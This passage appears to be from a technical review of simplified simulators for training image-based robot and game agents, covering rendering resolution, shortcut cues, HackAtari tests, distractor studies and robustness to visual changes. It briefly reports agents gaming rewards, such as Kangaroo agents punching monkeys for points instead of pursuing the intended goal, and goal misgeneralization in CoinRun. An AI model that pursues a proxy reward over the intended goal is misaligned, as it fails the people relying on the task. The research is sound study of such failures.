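Over a whole training run, the speedup from lowering image resolution can level off early. Yin and colleagues trained a separate driving policy at each of five resolutions, using 32 H100s. Training ran at about 284,000 steps per second with 384 × 216 pixels per camera, and at 1.3 million with 96 × 54, a sixteenth as many pixels. Cutting the pixels to a ninth of that, at 32 × 18, raised the speed only to 1.5 million. Safety measures such as collisions were about the same at all five resolutions, but policies with larger images reached more goals and drove further between infractions. There was therefore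 little reason to go below 96 × 54. Yin and colleagues expect that training at low resolution and raising it near the end would give most of the benefit of large images with a fraction of the compute.

Memory matters more for methods that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. The robot-arm agents of Almuzairee and Christensen do this with 16 × 16 colour images. At one byte per colour value, each image takes 768 bytes, so a million fit in 0.8 gigabytes. A million images at 128 × 128 would take 49 gigabytes, about twice the memory of the RTX 3090 they used. Storing a million experiences instead of 100,000 raised final success by 7%.

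These tiny images also worked on the physical robot. The policies succeeded in 73 of 80 trials across eight tasks, including lifting and stacking, and policies with 32 × 32 images did exactly as well. With images smaller than 16 × 16, training still succeeded in the simulator, but the policies failed on the robot. Almuzairee and Christensen attribute this mainly to overfitting. The result is worrying for anyone choosing a resolution, because they could not have told from the simulator score that the images were too small.

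### When the goal falls below one pixel

Their camera sits on the robot's wrist, close to the objects. A robot looking for a kettle across a kitchen is in a different position, and a short calculation shows how different. For an ordinary camera facing an object, the object's width in the image is

width in pixels = W · s / (2 · d · tan(θ/2))

Here W is the width of the image in pixels, s is the width of the object, d is its distance, and θ is the camera's horizontal field of view. The denominator is the width of the scene that fits in the image at that distance.

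Suppose the kettle is 15 cm wide and 6 metres away, and the field of view is 90 degrees. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the image covers a width of 12 metres at that distance. In an image 512 pixels wide, the kettle spans 512 × 0.15 / 12 = 6.4 pixels. It spans 1.6 pixels when the image is 128 pixels wide, 0.8 at 64 and 0.2 at 16.

The appearance of an object 0.8 pixels wide depends on how the renderer colours each pixel. The simplest method uses whatever colour lies at the pixel's centre. If the kettle is as tall as it is wide, it covers a pixel's centre in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of positions and fills that whole pixel. In the other 36% it is missing from the image, so it flickers as the robot moves.

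Averaging the colours over each pixel's area is safer. The kettle then contributes 64% of a pixel's colour if it falls entirely inside that pixel, or 16% of the colour of each of four pixels if it is centred on their shared corner. At 16 × 16, however, it contributes at most 4% of any pixel's colour. If the kettle differs from the wall by 100 brightness levels out of 255, it changes the pixel by at most 4 levels, which a slight change in lighting could hide.

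Almuzairee and Christensen got better results by rendering images at high resolution and averaging them down than by rendering them directly at low resolution. *Pictura* gets a similar effect with less computation by calculating how much of each pixel a shape covers, which keeps thin lane markings visible at low resolution.

Averaging preserves a trace of a small object but loses its details. The image-based driving policy ran red lights at a rate of 0.058, compared with 0.009 for the policy that received exact positions and the state of each light. Yin and colleagues think this may be because a traffic light spans only a few pixels.

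Distance is the easiest thing to change. In the 64-pixel image, the kettle is one pixel wide at 4.8 metres and three pixels wide at 1.6 metres, so a robot that explores the room may still find it. Narrowing the field of view to 60 degrees would widen the kettle from 0.8 pixels to 1.4, but the robot would see less of the kitchen at once. The problem is much smaller for a wrist camera, because a 3 cm cube 10 cm away spans 2.4 pixels even in a 16 × 16 image with a 90-degree view.

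### Depth instead of colour

The batch renderer of *Isaac Lab*, also called the tiled renderer, produced colour images as fast as depth images, even though depth images need neither textures nor lighting. The paper gives no reason. This may be partly because the renderer can draw colour at a lower resolution and enlarge it, whereas it always computes depth at full resolution.

Switching to depth saves time if it lets the developer use a simpler renderer. *Isaac Lab*'s ray-cast camera computes only distances. In tests on one RTX Pro 6000, with each camera mounted on a four-legged robot, it was faster than the tiled renderer at low resolutions and slower at high ones, as expected if each extra pixel needs another ray. It also used slightly less memory. When a robot hand learned from 64 × 64 images, the ray-cast camera gave higher training throughput on a single GPU, but the tiled renderer gave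 higher throughput with several GPUs and many environments.

Depth images leave out print and light as well as differences in paint, so the robot can't read a label or see whether the kettle's switch is lit. Flat things such as a floor marking or a sheet of paper on the table practically vanish. Distant objects are also harder to tell from their background. A kettle 10 cm in front of a wall 6 metres away differs from the wall by less than 2% in depth. With the ray-cast camera, developers also choose which meshes the rays can hit, so if they leave out a chair, the robot can bump into it but never see it.

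### Fewer objects

Removing objects saves the simulator the work of moving them, checking them for collisions and drawing them. In *Isaac Lab*'s tests, adding objects slowed the ray-cast camera less than proportionally, so deleting half the furniture would less than double the camera's speed. Removing objects may help more where physics is the bottleneck, as physics was in *Megaverse* when the cubes were left unmerged.

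Removing objects changes the task more than the other simplifications do. With fewer obstacles, the robot gets less practice at steering around things, and with fewer distractors, it can succeed even if it recognizes kettles only crudely. Surrounding objects also give clues to where a target is, which is partly why Wu and colleagues place bicycles by bike racks and umbrellas near bus stops.

Objects also hide other objects, and agents can learn to be careful where their view is blocked. *Pictura* includes walls that block the view. When Yin and colleagues tested their image policy at blind corners, it approached slowly whether or not a car was hidden there. The policy that received exact positions, including those of hidden cars, sped up when the corner was empty. In a simulator without walls, the image policy would have had little reason to learn caution at corners.

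### Comparing published speeds

*PyBatchRender* reports up to a million frames per second for a scene of a pole balancing on a cart, drawn with a few simple shapes at 64 × 64 pixels. Most of the speed comes from better software rather than the simple scene. On an RTX 4090, moving the control of objects from Python loops to the GPU made rendering 107 times faster without removing any detail.

*NavVerse* renders about 20 frames per second, and *PyBatchRender* renders about 80,000 times as many on the same model of graphics card. *NavVerse*'s images have 75 times as many pixels, but *PyBatchRender* still draws about a thousand times as many pixels per second. Neither simulator's frame rate helps predict the other's. *NavVerse*'s scenes are furnished buildings and city streets with realistic lighting, and each copy of the simulator runs its own scene.

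The speed difference between two renderers drawing the same scene can depend on the hardware. Yin and colleagues wrote a second version of their renderer using Madrona's rasteriser. The original was 2.2 to 5 times faster than the Madrona version on an A100, and 10 to 19 times faster on the newer H100, where the original sped up and the Madrona version slowed down for lack of rasterising circuitry. Speed comparisons also depend on what the scene contains, so when they compared their renderer with an earlier simulator, they left out the walls to match its published tests.

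Learning also takes computing time, so training runs slower than simulation alone. On one RTX 3090, *Megaverse* simulated 327,000 frames per second but trained at only 42,700. It was 54 times faster than an older simulator, DeepMind Lab, when neither was training an agent, and 9 times faster when both were. *Pictura* can render views for up to 500,000 agent steps per second on one H100, but reached about 41,000 per GPU when training on 32 of them. The units can also be misleading, because each of those agent steps includes four camera images, so 500,000 steps produce two million images.

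A published speed is useful for planning only if the scene, image size, graphics card and learning method are similar to your own, so the table below leaves speeds out.

| Simplification | Where it saves | What the agent loses | Tasks likely to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer triangles | Drawing with a rasteriser; loading scenes; physics, if collision shapes also get simpler | Exact outlines, thin parts | Gripping handles, fitting parts together |
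| No textures | GPU memory, which allows more environments | Labels, signs, surface patterns, landmarks | Finding a shop or a labelled product, navigating between similar rooms |
| Flat lighting | Extra drawing passes or rays | Shadows, highlights, the curve of a surface | Stacking, inserting, judging height from above |
| Lower resolution | Drawing, storage and the neural network | Small or distant objects, fine detail | Searching large rooms, obeying traffic lights |
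| Depth instead of colour | Texture memory; drawing, if a simpler renderer becomes possible | Colour, print, lights, flat objects | Choosing an object by colour, following floor markings |
| Fewer objects | Physics, drawing and memory | Obstacles, distractors, hiding places, contextual clues | Driving through clutter, searching, approaching blind corners |

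## Why image-based agents fail when textures or objects change

Every simplification changes the cues an agent can learn from. When several cues lead to the same reward, training does not determine which one the policy uses, and the difference may not show until the images change. The agent can then fail because its cue is missing or because something else in the new scene resembles it.

### How reward attaches a policy to a cue

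Policy-gradient methods such as PPO repeat a cycle. The agent acts for a while, and the learning program then calculates each action's advantage A, which is how much better things went after the action than expected. The program adjusts the network's weights w to make actions with a positive advantage more likely in similar images, and actions with a negative advantage less likely:

change in w ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | o)

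The last term is the direction of change that makes action a more probable for image o. Every image feature that contributed to the action gets credit, whether or not it was related to the reward. Features that appear at random gain credit about as often as they lose it, so they have little effect over many episodes. Features that always accompany good actions keep gaining credit. If two of these features always occur together, the formula provides no way to tell which one matters.

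A small calculation shows what happens to such a pair. Suppose the robot only has to turn towards a red kettle, which stands to its left or right in a bare room. Its policy adds up a colour signal and a shape signal, and turns left with a probability that depends on the total:

score = w_colour · x_colour + w_shape · x_shape

probability of turning left = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Both signals are positive when the kettle is on the left and negative when it is on the right. A red blob stands out more than an outline in a small, flatly coloured image, so we assume the colour signal has size 3 and the shape signal size 1. The two always change together, so every update raises the colour weight three times as much as the shape weight. Both weights start at zero. When they reach 1.5 for colour and 0.5 for shape, the score is 5, of which colour supplies 4.5, and the robot turns the correct way 99.3%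 of the time. It now makes so few mistakes that the updates are tiny, and the shape weight practically stops growing.

But networks start from random weights. If the colour weight starts at −0.5 and the shape weight at 1.5, the same updates take them to 1 and 2, and the score is again 5. The two policies behave identically in the bare room throughout training, although shape contributes four times as much to one as to the other. More training on the same images would not change this, because every update adds colour and shape in the same ratio to both policies.

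Real networks are far more complicated, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the same kind of arbitrariness in their maze agents. A yellow line on a black background shows up equally in the red and green channels of an image. When they gave 100 identically trained agents a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. In another run of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and its training score would not have distinguished it from the others.

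Chance is not the only influence. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a policy may adopt a cue because it is easier to learn, even if another feature predicts the right action better. If u is the feature that matters and v is the accidental cue, the ideal policy satisfies

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

so that changing v alone leaves the action probabilities as they were. A policy that relies on a shortcut breaks this equality. In robot training data, v may be the camera's viewpoint, the background or the lighting, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) notes. A simplified simulator can make matters worse by making v both conspicuous and perfectly reliable.

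### A red towel and a missing poster

A red towel added to the room gives the same colour signal as the kettle but no shape signal. The table shows how the two policies from the calculation respond to it. The "colour policy" has weights 1.5 and 0.5, and the "mixed policy" has weights 1 and 2.

| What the robot has in view | Colour policy | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Red kettle | Turns to the kettle 99% of the time | 99% |
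| Red kettle on one side, red towel on the other | Turns to the kettle 62% of the time | 88% |
| Blue kettle | Turns to the kettle 62% of the time | 88% |
| Red towel | Turns to the towel 99% of the time | 95% |

The mixed policy does much better when the kettle is in view, but both policies go to the towel when they see it without the kettle. In the bare room, reaching something red always ended the episode, so neither policy has learned to leave a red object and keep looking. If a furnished kitchen contains three other red objects and the robot stops at the first one it comes across, it will find the kettle about a quarter of the time.

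An agent can also fail because the test images lack a detail it relied on in training. Suppose the training room has a poster one metre wide above the kettle. From 6 metres away, in a 64-pixel image with a 90-degree view, the poster spans 5.3 pixels and the kettle only 0.8. Steering by the poster is sensible at that distance, and it earns full reward as long as the kettle stays underneath. In a test simulator without textures, the poster vanishes, and the robot circles the room without finding the kettle.

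Starting the robot close to the kettle helps to explain the failure. At 1 metre the kettle spans 4.8 pixels, so the robot has the information it needs. If it succeeds from 1 metre but not from 6, it has lost a useful landmark. If it fails from both, it may never have learned to recognise the kettle, or the blank wall may disturb the network in some other way. Moving the poster to the opposite wall would help distinguish these explanations, because a robot that steers by the poster should then drive straight to the wrong side of the room.

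### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, were the first to notice that Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle. The paddle's height and the ball's height have a correlation above 99%, so an agent can play well by tracking either.

Delfosse and colleagues studied SCoBots, agents whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot receives a list of objects instead of an image, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. They found that in Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable cue because the ball flickers.

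Delfosse and colleagues next made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing. This changed the observations but not the rules of the game. Both the SCoBots and ordinary agents that learn from images fell to the level of random play. When they trained SCoBots without the opponent in their inputs, the agents could play both versions of the game. The ball therefore provides enough information, but the original agents had not learned to use it.

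The evidence for the image-based agents is less direct, because nobody can read their rule from a tree. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a network's output, highlighted the ball and both paddles. A person seeing such a map would probably conclude that the agent was playing sensibly.

### HackAtari

Blüml and colleagues applied the same idea to many more games with HackAtari, a suite of modified games. A preprint on the suite, *HackAtari* (2024), came out a year earlier. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari edits the console's memory while a game runs. To make the Pong opponent lazy, for example, the researchers located the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value shows that the ball is heading for the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's height with the previous value, so the paddle stands still. The suite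 has more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

The main experiment covered 17 of these games. The paper's detailed list contains 32 variations, though the paper gives the number as 30 in one place. Blüml and colleagues tested six types of image-based agent, mostly using already trained agents from public collections. Four of them (DQN, MDQN, C51 and i-DQN) learn to predict the return of each action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. All six had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, and each then played 30 episodes of every variation without further training. C51 agents were available for only 12 games.

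Blüml and colleagues tested whether the variations were easy by recruiting people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Each person practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. The analysis included 128 of the 160 people who finished, though the paper gives the number as 134 in one passage. Average scores rose clearly on the variations of 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars replace two of the banks, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze is different.

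The agents' scores mostly changed in the opposite direction. The table shows a selection, with scores on the original game followed by those on the variation.

| Variation | What changes | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player coloured red | Colour | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | Colour | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| StarGunner: no mountains | Objects | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |
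| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | Objects and sources of points | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | Rules | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | Rules | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |

The colour changes are the most relevant to simplified simulators because they alter only the game's appearance. Some greatly reduced agents' scores. In Boxing, the scores of all six types of image-based agent fell from between 77 and 99 points to about the level of random play. In River Raid, a new colour scheme cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, below the 1,476 that random actions earn.

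In Breakout, the effect of a colour change depends on which objects change. When all the blocks turned red, PPO scored 413, slightly more than its usual 391. When the paddle and ball turned red, it scored 4. The blocks cover far more of the screen, so the amount of change can't explain the difference. The agent seems to recognise the right objects by their shade, whereas in Pong it follows the wrong object. PPO received greyscale images, in which turning an object red only changes its brightness. A simpler explanation may be that the new grey is close to the background, which could make the ball hard to find in the agent's image although it is obvious to a person.

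Removing objects had mixed effects. The mountains in StarGunner, a space shooter, are probably just scenery, yet without them PPO lost almost half its score while IMPALA lost nothing. In Kangaroo, scores fell to zero when the monkeys were removed, which has little to do with recognising images. The player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points, as Delfosse and colleagues point out. Agents trained on that reward tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch, which earns nothing once the monkeys are gone.

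Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of ordinary images, which separates failures caused by changed appearance from failures of strategy. One type receives a mask that shows only where the objects are. It scored 96 in Boxing with either player colour, and its River Raid score barely changed with the new colours. But when the cars in Freeway were stopped, its score fell from 33 to 0. Hiding colours and backgrounds can therefore protect an agent against visual changes, but not against changes in how the game behaves. SCoBots, another type, held up best of all, with an overall fall of about 20%, but they also lost heavily in some games with altered rules.

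### Easier for people, unfamiliar to the network

Earlier studies had often made games harder, so a lower score could reflect the extra difficulty. Blüml and colleagues chose easier variations to rule this out, and they conclude that the drops in score show a consistent reliance on shortcuts. But an easier game can still produce images unlike any in training. Their PPO agents receive the last four frames together, which lets them detect movement. In normal Freeway the cars move between frames, but when the cars are stopped, all four frames show them in the same places. A person would still recognize the cars, but the network may never have received such an input, so its output is more or less arbitrary, whether or not it relied on a shortcut before.

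The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Blüml and colleagues measure the change in performance relative to random play:

change = [(score on variation − random score there) − (original score − random score)] / |original score − random score|

In Pong, random play scores about −20.6. When the game switched to the lazy-opponent version, PPO's lead over random play fell by 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6, while people's lead rose by 55%, from 5.4 points to 8.4. The actual scores on that version were closer than these percentages suggest, with people averaging −12 and PPO −15. After the drop, PPO was about as good as a beginner. In Boxing, people scored slightly below random play on both versions, so they had no lead over random play to lose when the colour changed.

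People had other advantages too. They always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. Freeway players also read beforehand that all the cars would be stopped, according to the instructions that Blüml and colleagues reproduce.

IMPALA coped with the stopped cars and nearly kept its score against the lazy opponent, so agents don't always fail when something is unfamiliar. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training procedure may explain its robustness. The type of image network could also matter, but the paper is inconsistent about whether PPO used a similar one. Still, even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people played.

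### The distractor tests of 2019

An older experiment shows how to learn more from such tests. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues trained agents to reach a red sphere with two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco. All the agents received 64 × 64 colour images, and some also received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. Half of the agents trained with the simulator's standard appearance, and the other half with domain randomisation, which changed the colours and textures of everything except the target at every step.

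Dai and colleagues then added a second object that none of the agents had seen in training. It was a yellow sphere, a blue sphere or a red cube, each about the size of the target. Yellow, unlike blue, contains red in an image's colour channels. The table shows how often agents with joint readings reached the target.

| Arm and training | No distractor | Yellow sphere | Blue sphere | Red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
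| Fetch, standard | 100.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 24.3% |
| Fetch, randomised | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Jaco, standard | 99.5% | 45.1% | 91.4% | 25.8% |
| Jaco, randomised | 99.1% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 97.0% |

The blue sphere, a control, was as unfamiliar as the other two objects and had the target's shape, but it did little harm, so a new object alone was not the problem. The standard agents failed mostly when the new object was red or, for Jaco, yellow. Dai and colleagues infer that the standard Jaco agents were looking for a large patch with a red component. Fetch agents trained without joint readings did better with the cube, at 77.5%. Dai and colleagues think those agents developed better vision because they had to find the arm in the image, though Jaco agents trained without joint readings managed only 27.4%.

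The randomised agents seem to have learned the target's shape as well as its colour, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Dai and colleagues also tested the best agent of each type with the distractor in nine different positions. With the red cube, the randomised agents now succeeded only 41% to 50% of the time, though they still did better than the standard agents, at 18% to 44%.

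The same paper shows that a fall in score doesn't always mean the agent relied on a shortcut. Jaco agents trained with randomisation and without joint readings did almost perfectly on randomised images, but succeeded only 65% of the time with the simulator's plain standard look. The random textures carried no information about where the target was, so the plain scene did not remove a useful cue. To test whether the agents had learned to pick out the only object that didn't flicker, Dai and colleagues trained agents with textures that stayed fixed within each episode. The gap remained, and they attribute it to overfitting to the randomised images.

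Dai and colleagues also made the robot arm invisible, and nearly all the agents' success rates fell to about zero. This could mean that the agents located the arm by sight, but they acknowledge that a scene without an arm may have been too unfamiliar. The exception is easier to interpret. Jaco agents with randomisation and joint readings still succeeded 92% of the time, so they did not need to see the arm.

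### Setting the cue against the goal

Stronger evidence for a shortcut comes from putting the suspected cue and the real goal in different places and recording where the agent goes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this idea to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If task A always appeared with visual cue A in training, and task B with cue B, the test swaps the cues. The paper reports a shortcut rate, the percentage of test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one it was given.

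Suppose we test the robot from the poster example 100 times with the poster on the wrong wall. It succeeds 20 times, goes to the poster 65 times and wanders aimlessly 15 times, so its shortcut rate is 65%. Another robot might also succeed 20 times but go to the poster only 5 times and wander the other 75. Both have a success rate of 20%, but only the first robot has clearly learned to follow the poster.

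*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses the same kind of test on non-visual tasks. In training, factual questions carried a particular text tag, and agents usually answered them with a web search. When the tag appeared on a maths question, the agents searched the web instead of running code.

Some visits to the wrong object will be accidents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimated how many by testing an agent in mazes that contained a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they treated a rate of 80% as full preference for an object. They also measured how many steps the agents took. A trained agent reaches a goal in about 4 steps and a random one in 96, so an agent that reaches the wrong object in 4 steps is heading for it competently.

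*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trained on a version of CoinRun, a platform game, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. A network that was merely confused by the new images would be unlikely to play that well.

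Where possible, the change should also affect only the images, as with the invisible paddle in Pong or the repainted houses of Srivastava and colleagues, where the navigation problem stayed the same. The lazy opponent is a weaker test in this respect, but it separates the two cues. Recording whether the agent's paddle follows the ball or stays level with the opponent's would therefore be much more informative than recording the score.

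Retraining can also test whether a failure comes from two cues that always occur together. If it does, separating them in some of the training episodes should reduce the failure. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. But a small amount of variation isn't always enough. In a maze game where the goal was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using the location as a cue until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

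## Finding which visual changes an agent depends on

Moving the poster to the wrong wall tests whether the agent depends on it, but a tester has to suspect the poster first. When a policy fails in a new simulator, the floor, light, furniture and kettle have usually all changed at once, and any of them could be the cause. A more systematic test keeps the layout, goal and starting positions fixed and changes one visual factor at a time. It then combines the changes step by step, because an agent may handle each change alone but fail when several occur together.

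Srivastava and colleagues ran this test on navigation agents and compared several ways of building them. The results above on repainted houses and swapped goal objects come from their study.

### One house in many versions

The study used five houses from ProcTHOR, a collection of computer-generated homes. The agent can stand at points on a 25 cm grid, with 128 points in the smallest house and 681 in the largest. The goal object, which never moves, is a bed in three houses, a fridge in one and a television in one. Each agent trained for 300,000 steps in a single house. Srivastava and colleagues kept a fifth of the points out of training, drew 25 starting positions and headings from them, and used the same 25 in every version of the house.

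They then built versions that each changed one of six factors: the materials of walls, floors and ceilings; the lighting; the sky; the goal object; the other objects; or the clutter (two to eight small items on existing surfaces). They replaced objects with different models of the same type, so the shapes changed as well as the colours. One house had no replacement bed with the right footprint, so they changed the goal object in only four houses.

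A changed house had to pass three checks in the simulator. The agent had to be able to reach exactly the same places as before, all 25 starts had to remain usable, and the number of goal objects had to stay the same. Since the agent can't push anything, new objects don't affect how it moves.

The study tested eight types of agent, each trained five times in each house. Plain PPO learned its image network from scratch, and a second version did the same with random changes to the images' brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Three more PPO agents each used a frozen encoder (I-JEPA, MAE or DINOv2), which is an image network already trained on a large collection of pictures. Its weights stay fixed while a small network on top learns the task. The last three agents, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and TD-MPC2 with DINOv2, learn a world model, which predicts the results of actions. TD-MPC2 uses its model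 to compare possible action sequences before each move.

The table gives success rates. "Everything" means all the changes together.

| Agent | Unchanged | Clutter | Lighting | Sky | Other objects | Goal object | Surfaces | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| PPO, random colour changes | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
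| PPO + I-JEPA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| PPO + MAE | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| PPO + DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| TD-MPC2 + DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
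| Mean | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Five of DreamerV3's 25 runs never learned their house. The last column includes them and the others leave them out.

### New walls and a different bed

Clutter did not hurt performance, and new lighting hurt it very little. New surfaces hurt every type of agent and were clearly the most harmful single change for all but plain PPO. This may be partly because walls, floors and ceilings fill most of the view, and some of the loss may also come from missing landmarks.

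The effect of repainting varied widely between houses. Averaged over the agents, it lowered success from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another. Each house had only one repaint, so there is no way to tell whether the second house was unusually hard or its new paint unusually confusing. The ranking of the factors is more reliable. With any one house left out, changing the surfaces still lowers success by an average of 21 to 33 points, and no other single change lowers it by more than 10.

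A similar ranking appeared on a real robot arm that had learned by imitation to pick up objects. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested the arm with the same patterned paper covering either the table or the wall behind it. The arm succeeded 91.7% of the time in its usual surroundings, 88.9% with the new wall, 83.3% with new lighting and 52.8% with the new table. The new wall did less harm than the new lighting, perhaps because the training data varied more in backgrounds than in lighting.

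Replacing the goal object also hurt plain PPO's performance, and a harder route does not seem to explain the drop. In the house with the fridge, where the replacement moved the goal's surface furthest, PPO fell from 0.94 to 0.33, but TD-MPC2 stayed at 0.99. The PPO agents had apparently learned to recognise one particular fridge or bed. A simplified simulator with a single model of each object would make this more likely.

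DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also learned their image networks from scratch, yet the new goal object hardly affected them. They may have learned a more general representation of a bed, or only the bed's location. Moving the goal between episodes could distinguish these explanations, but this study did not do that.

### Image distance as a warning sign

Srivastava and colleagues tried two measures of the difference between images from the two simulators to predict how badly an agent will do. For the first, they counted how many pixels in the 25 starting views had each brightness level from 0 to 255, separately for red, green and blue. The distance between two houses is the average number of levels by which pixels would have to shift to turn one set of counts into the other.

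This measure weights every pixel equally, so small objects count for very little, even when the task depends on them. If a robot is looking for a kettle that covers 1% of its view, and every pixel of the kettle changes by 100 levels, the distance is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 level. Brightening the whole kitchen by 5 levels gives a distance of about 5.

In one house, swapping the bed changed the colours by 1 level and lowered plain PPO's success by 41 points, while the repaint changed them by about 71 levels and lowered success by 14 points. In another house, a repaint that changed the colours by only 27 levels cut PPO's success from 0.93 to 0.06.

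Across all the changed houses, the distance still had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the average loss of success. (Rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.) But this came largely from the repaints, which produced most of the big colour shifts and most of the big losses. Among changes without a repaint the correlation was 0.37, and among repaints it was 0.11. The distance can detect a repaint, which the tester already knows about, but it is a poor guide to which repaints will reduce success most.

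The second measure compares each view pixel by pixel, so it keeps some information about where the change is. It did better, with a correlation of 0.86 overall and 0.62 without repaints. But for plain PPO, the correlation without repaints was only 0.40.

Neither measure accounts for the kind of change, either. The new lighting and the new sky shifted the colours by almost the same amount, 5.6 and 5.4 levels, but PPO kept 0.93 under the new lighting and 0.75 under the new sky. The lighting changed the overall brightness, whereas the sky changed the colour balance indoors. In the house with the fridge, the sky shifted red by 17.5 levels and blue by 2.9. PPO agents trained with random hues and saturations kept 0.87 under the new sky, which is consistent with the change in colour balance causing the larger drop.

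A more promising approach measures how different the images are to the policy itself. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, took the list of numbers, φ, that a policy computes internally from an image, and compared it with the lists for training images:

distance(o) = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between φ(o) and φ of any training image)

In practice they averaged over the five or ten nearest training images. They set a threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it matched the policy's failure rate in ordinary conditions. They then used the share of images above it in new conditions to predict the failure rate there. They used an image-editing model to make the images of new conditions from existing ones, so they didn't need to photograph those conditions.

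More than 500 trials on a robot arm tested the predictions, using two policies and twelve changes such as coloured lights, a new table colour and a person standing nearby. The predicted order of the changes had rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with the actual order. The method also correctly predicted a surprising result, that a different table height would hurt performance much more than the person would.

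These policies learned by imitation, so the method may not work as well for agents trained with reinforcement learning. It could also miss some shortcuts. If a policy steers towards anything red, its φ for a red towel may be close to its φ for the red kettle, so the distance would be small even when the robot is about to drive to the wrong object.

### Combining the changes

Srivastava and colleagues added the changes cumulatively, starting with the least harmful. Plain PPO's score fell from 0.94 to 0.93 with clutter, 0.71 with lighting and sky as well, 0.44 with new objects and 0.29 with new surfaces. New surfaces lowered the score by 0.35 on their own but by only 0.15 as the last step, because most of the episodes they could have made fail were already failing. The drop at each step therefore depends on the order of the steps and is a poor measure of how much a factor matters.

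The losses from each change alone also don't sum to the loss from all the changes together. For plain PPO they sum to 0.94, which would have left it with no successes, but all the changes together lowered its success rate by only 0.64. For TD-MPC2 they sum to 0.34, but all the changes together lowered its success rate by 0.45.

Adding the losses from each visual change tends to overstate their combined effect, because an episode can fail only once. If each change ruined episodes independently, the share of episodes that survive all the changes would be the product of the shares that survive each one. With the rounded figures in the table, this predicts a success rate of about 0.26 for plain PPO, close to the actual 0.29, so independent failures could account for PPO's combined loss. For TD-MPC2 it predicts 0.67, well above the actual 0.53.

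Testing visual changes one at a time can miss an agent's failure when they are combined. In the house with the television, TD-MPC2 scored at least 0.86 after each change alone. Multiplying those scores gives an estimate of about 0.79 for all the changes together, but the agent actually scored about 0.3.

Studies of robot arms disagree about how often combined changes do more harm than the worst of them alone. Xie and colleagues tested 21 pairs of changes in simulation. For 16 pairs, success with both changes was within 6% of success with the more harmful one alone, and they concluded that factors can be studied separately. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) test more recent policies that follow written instructions, and their results suggest otherwise. *LIBERO-Plus* reports statistically significant interactions between pairs of changes. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, one policy succeeded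 at least 81.7% of the time under each of four changes, but at most 12.9% of the time under each of three combinations of them. These combinations are among the worst in that study, so they don't show how large the drop usually is.

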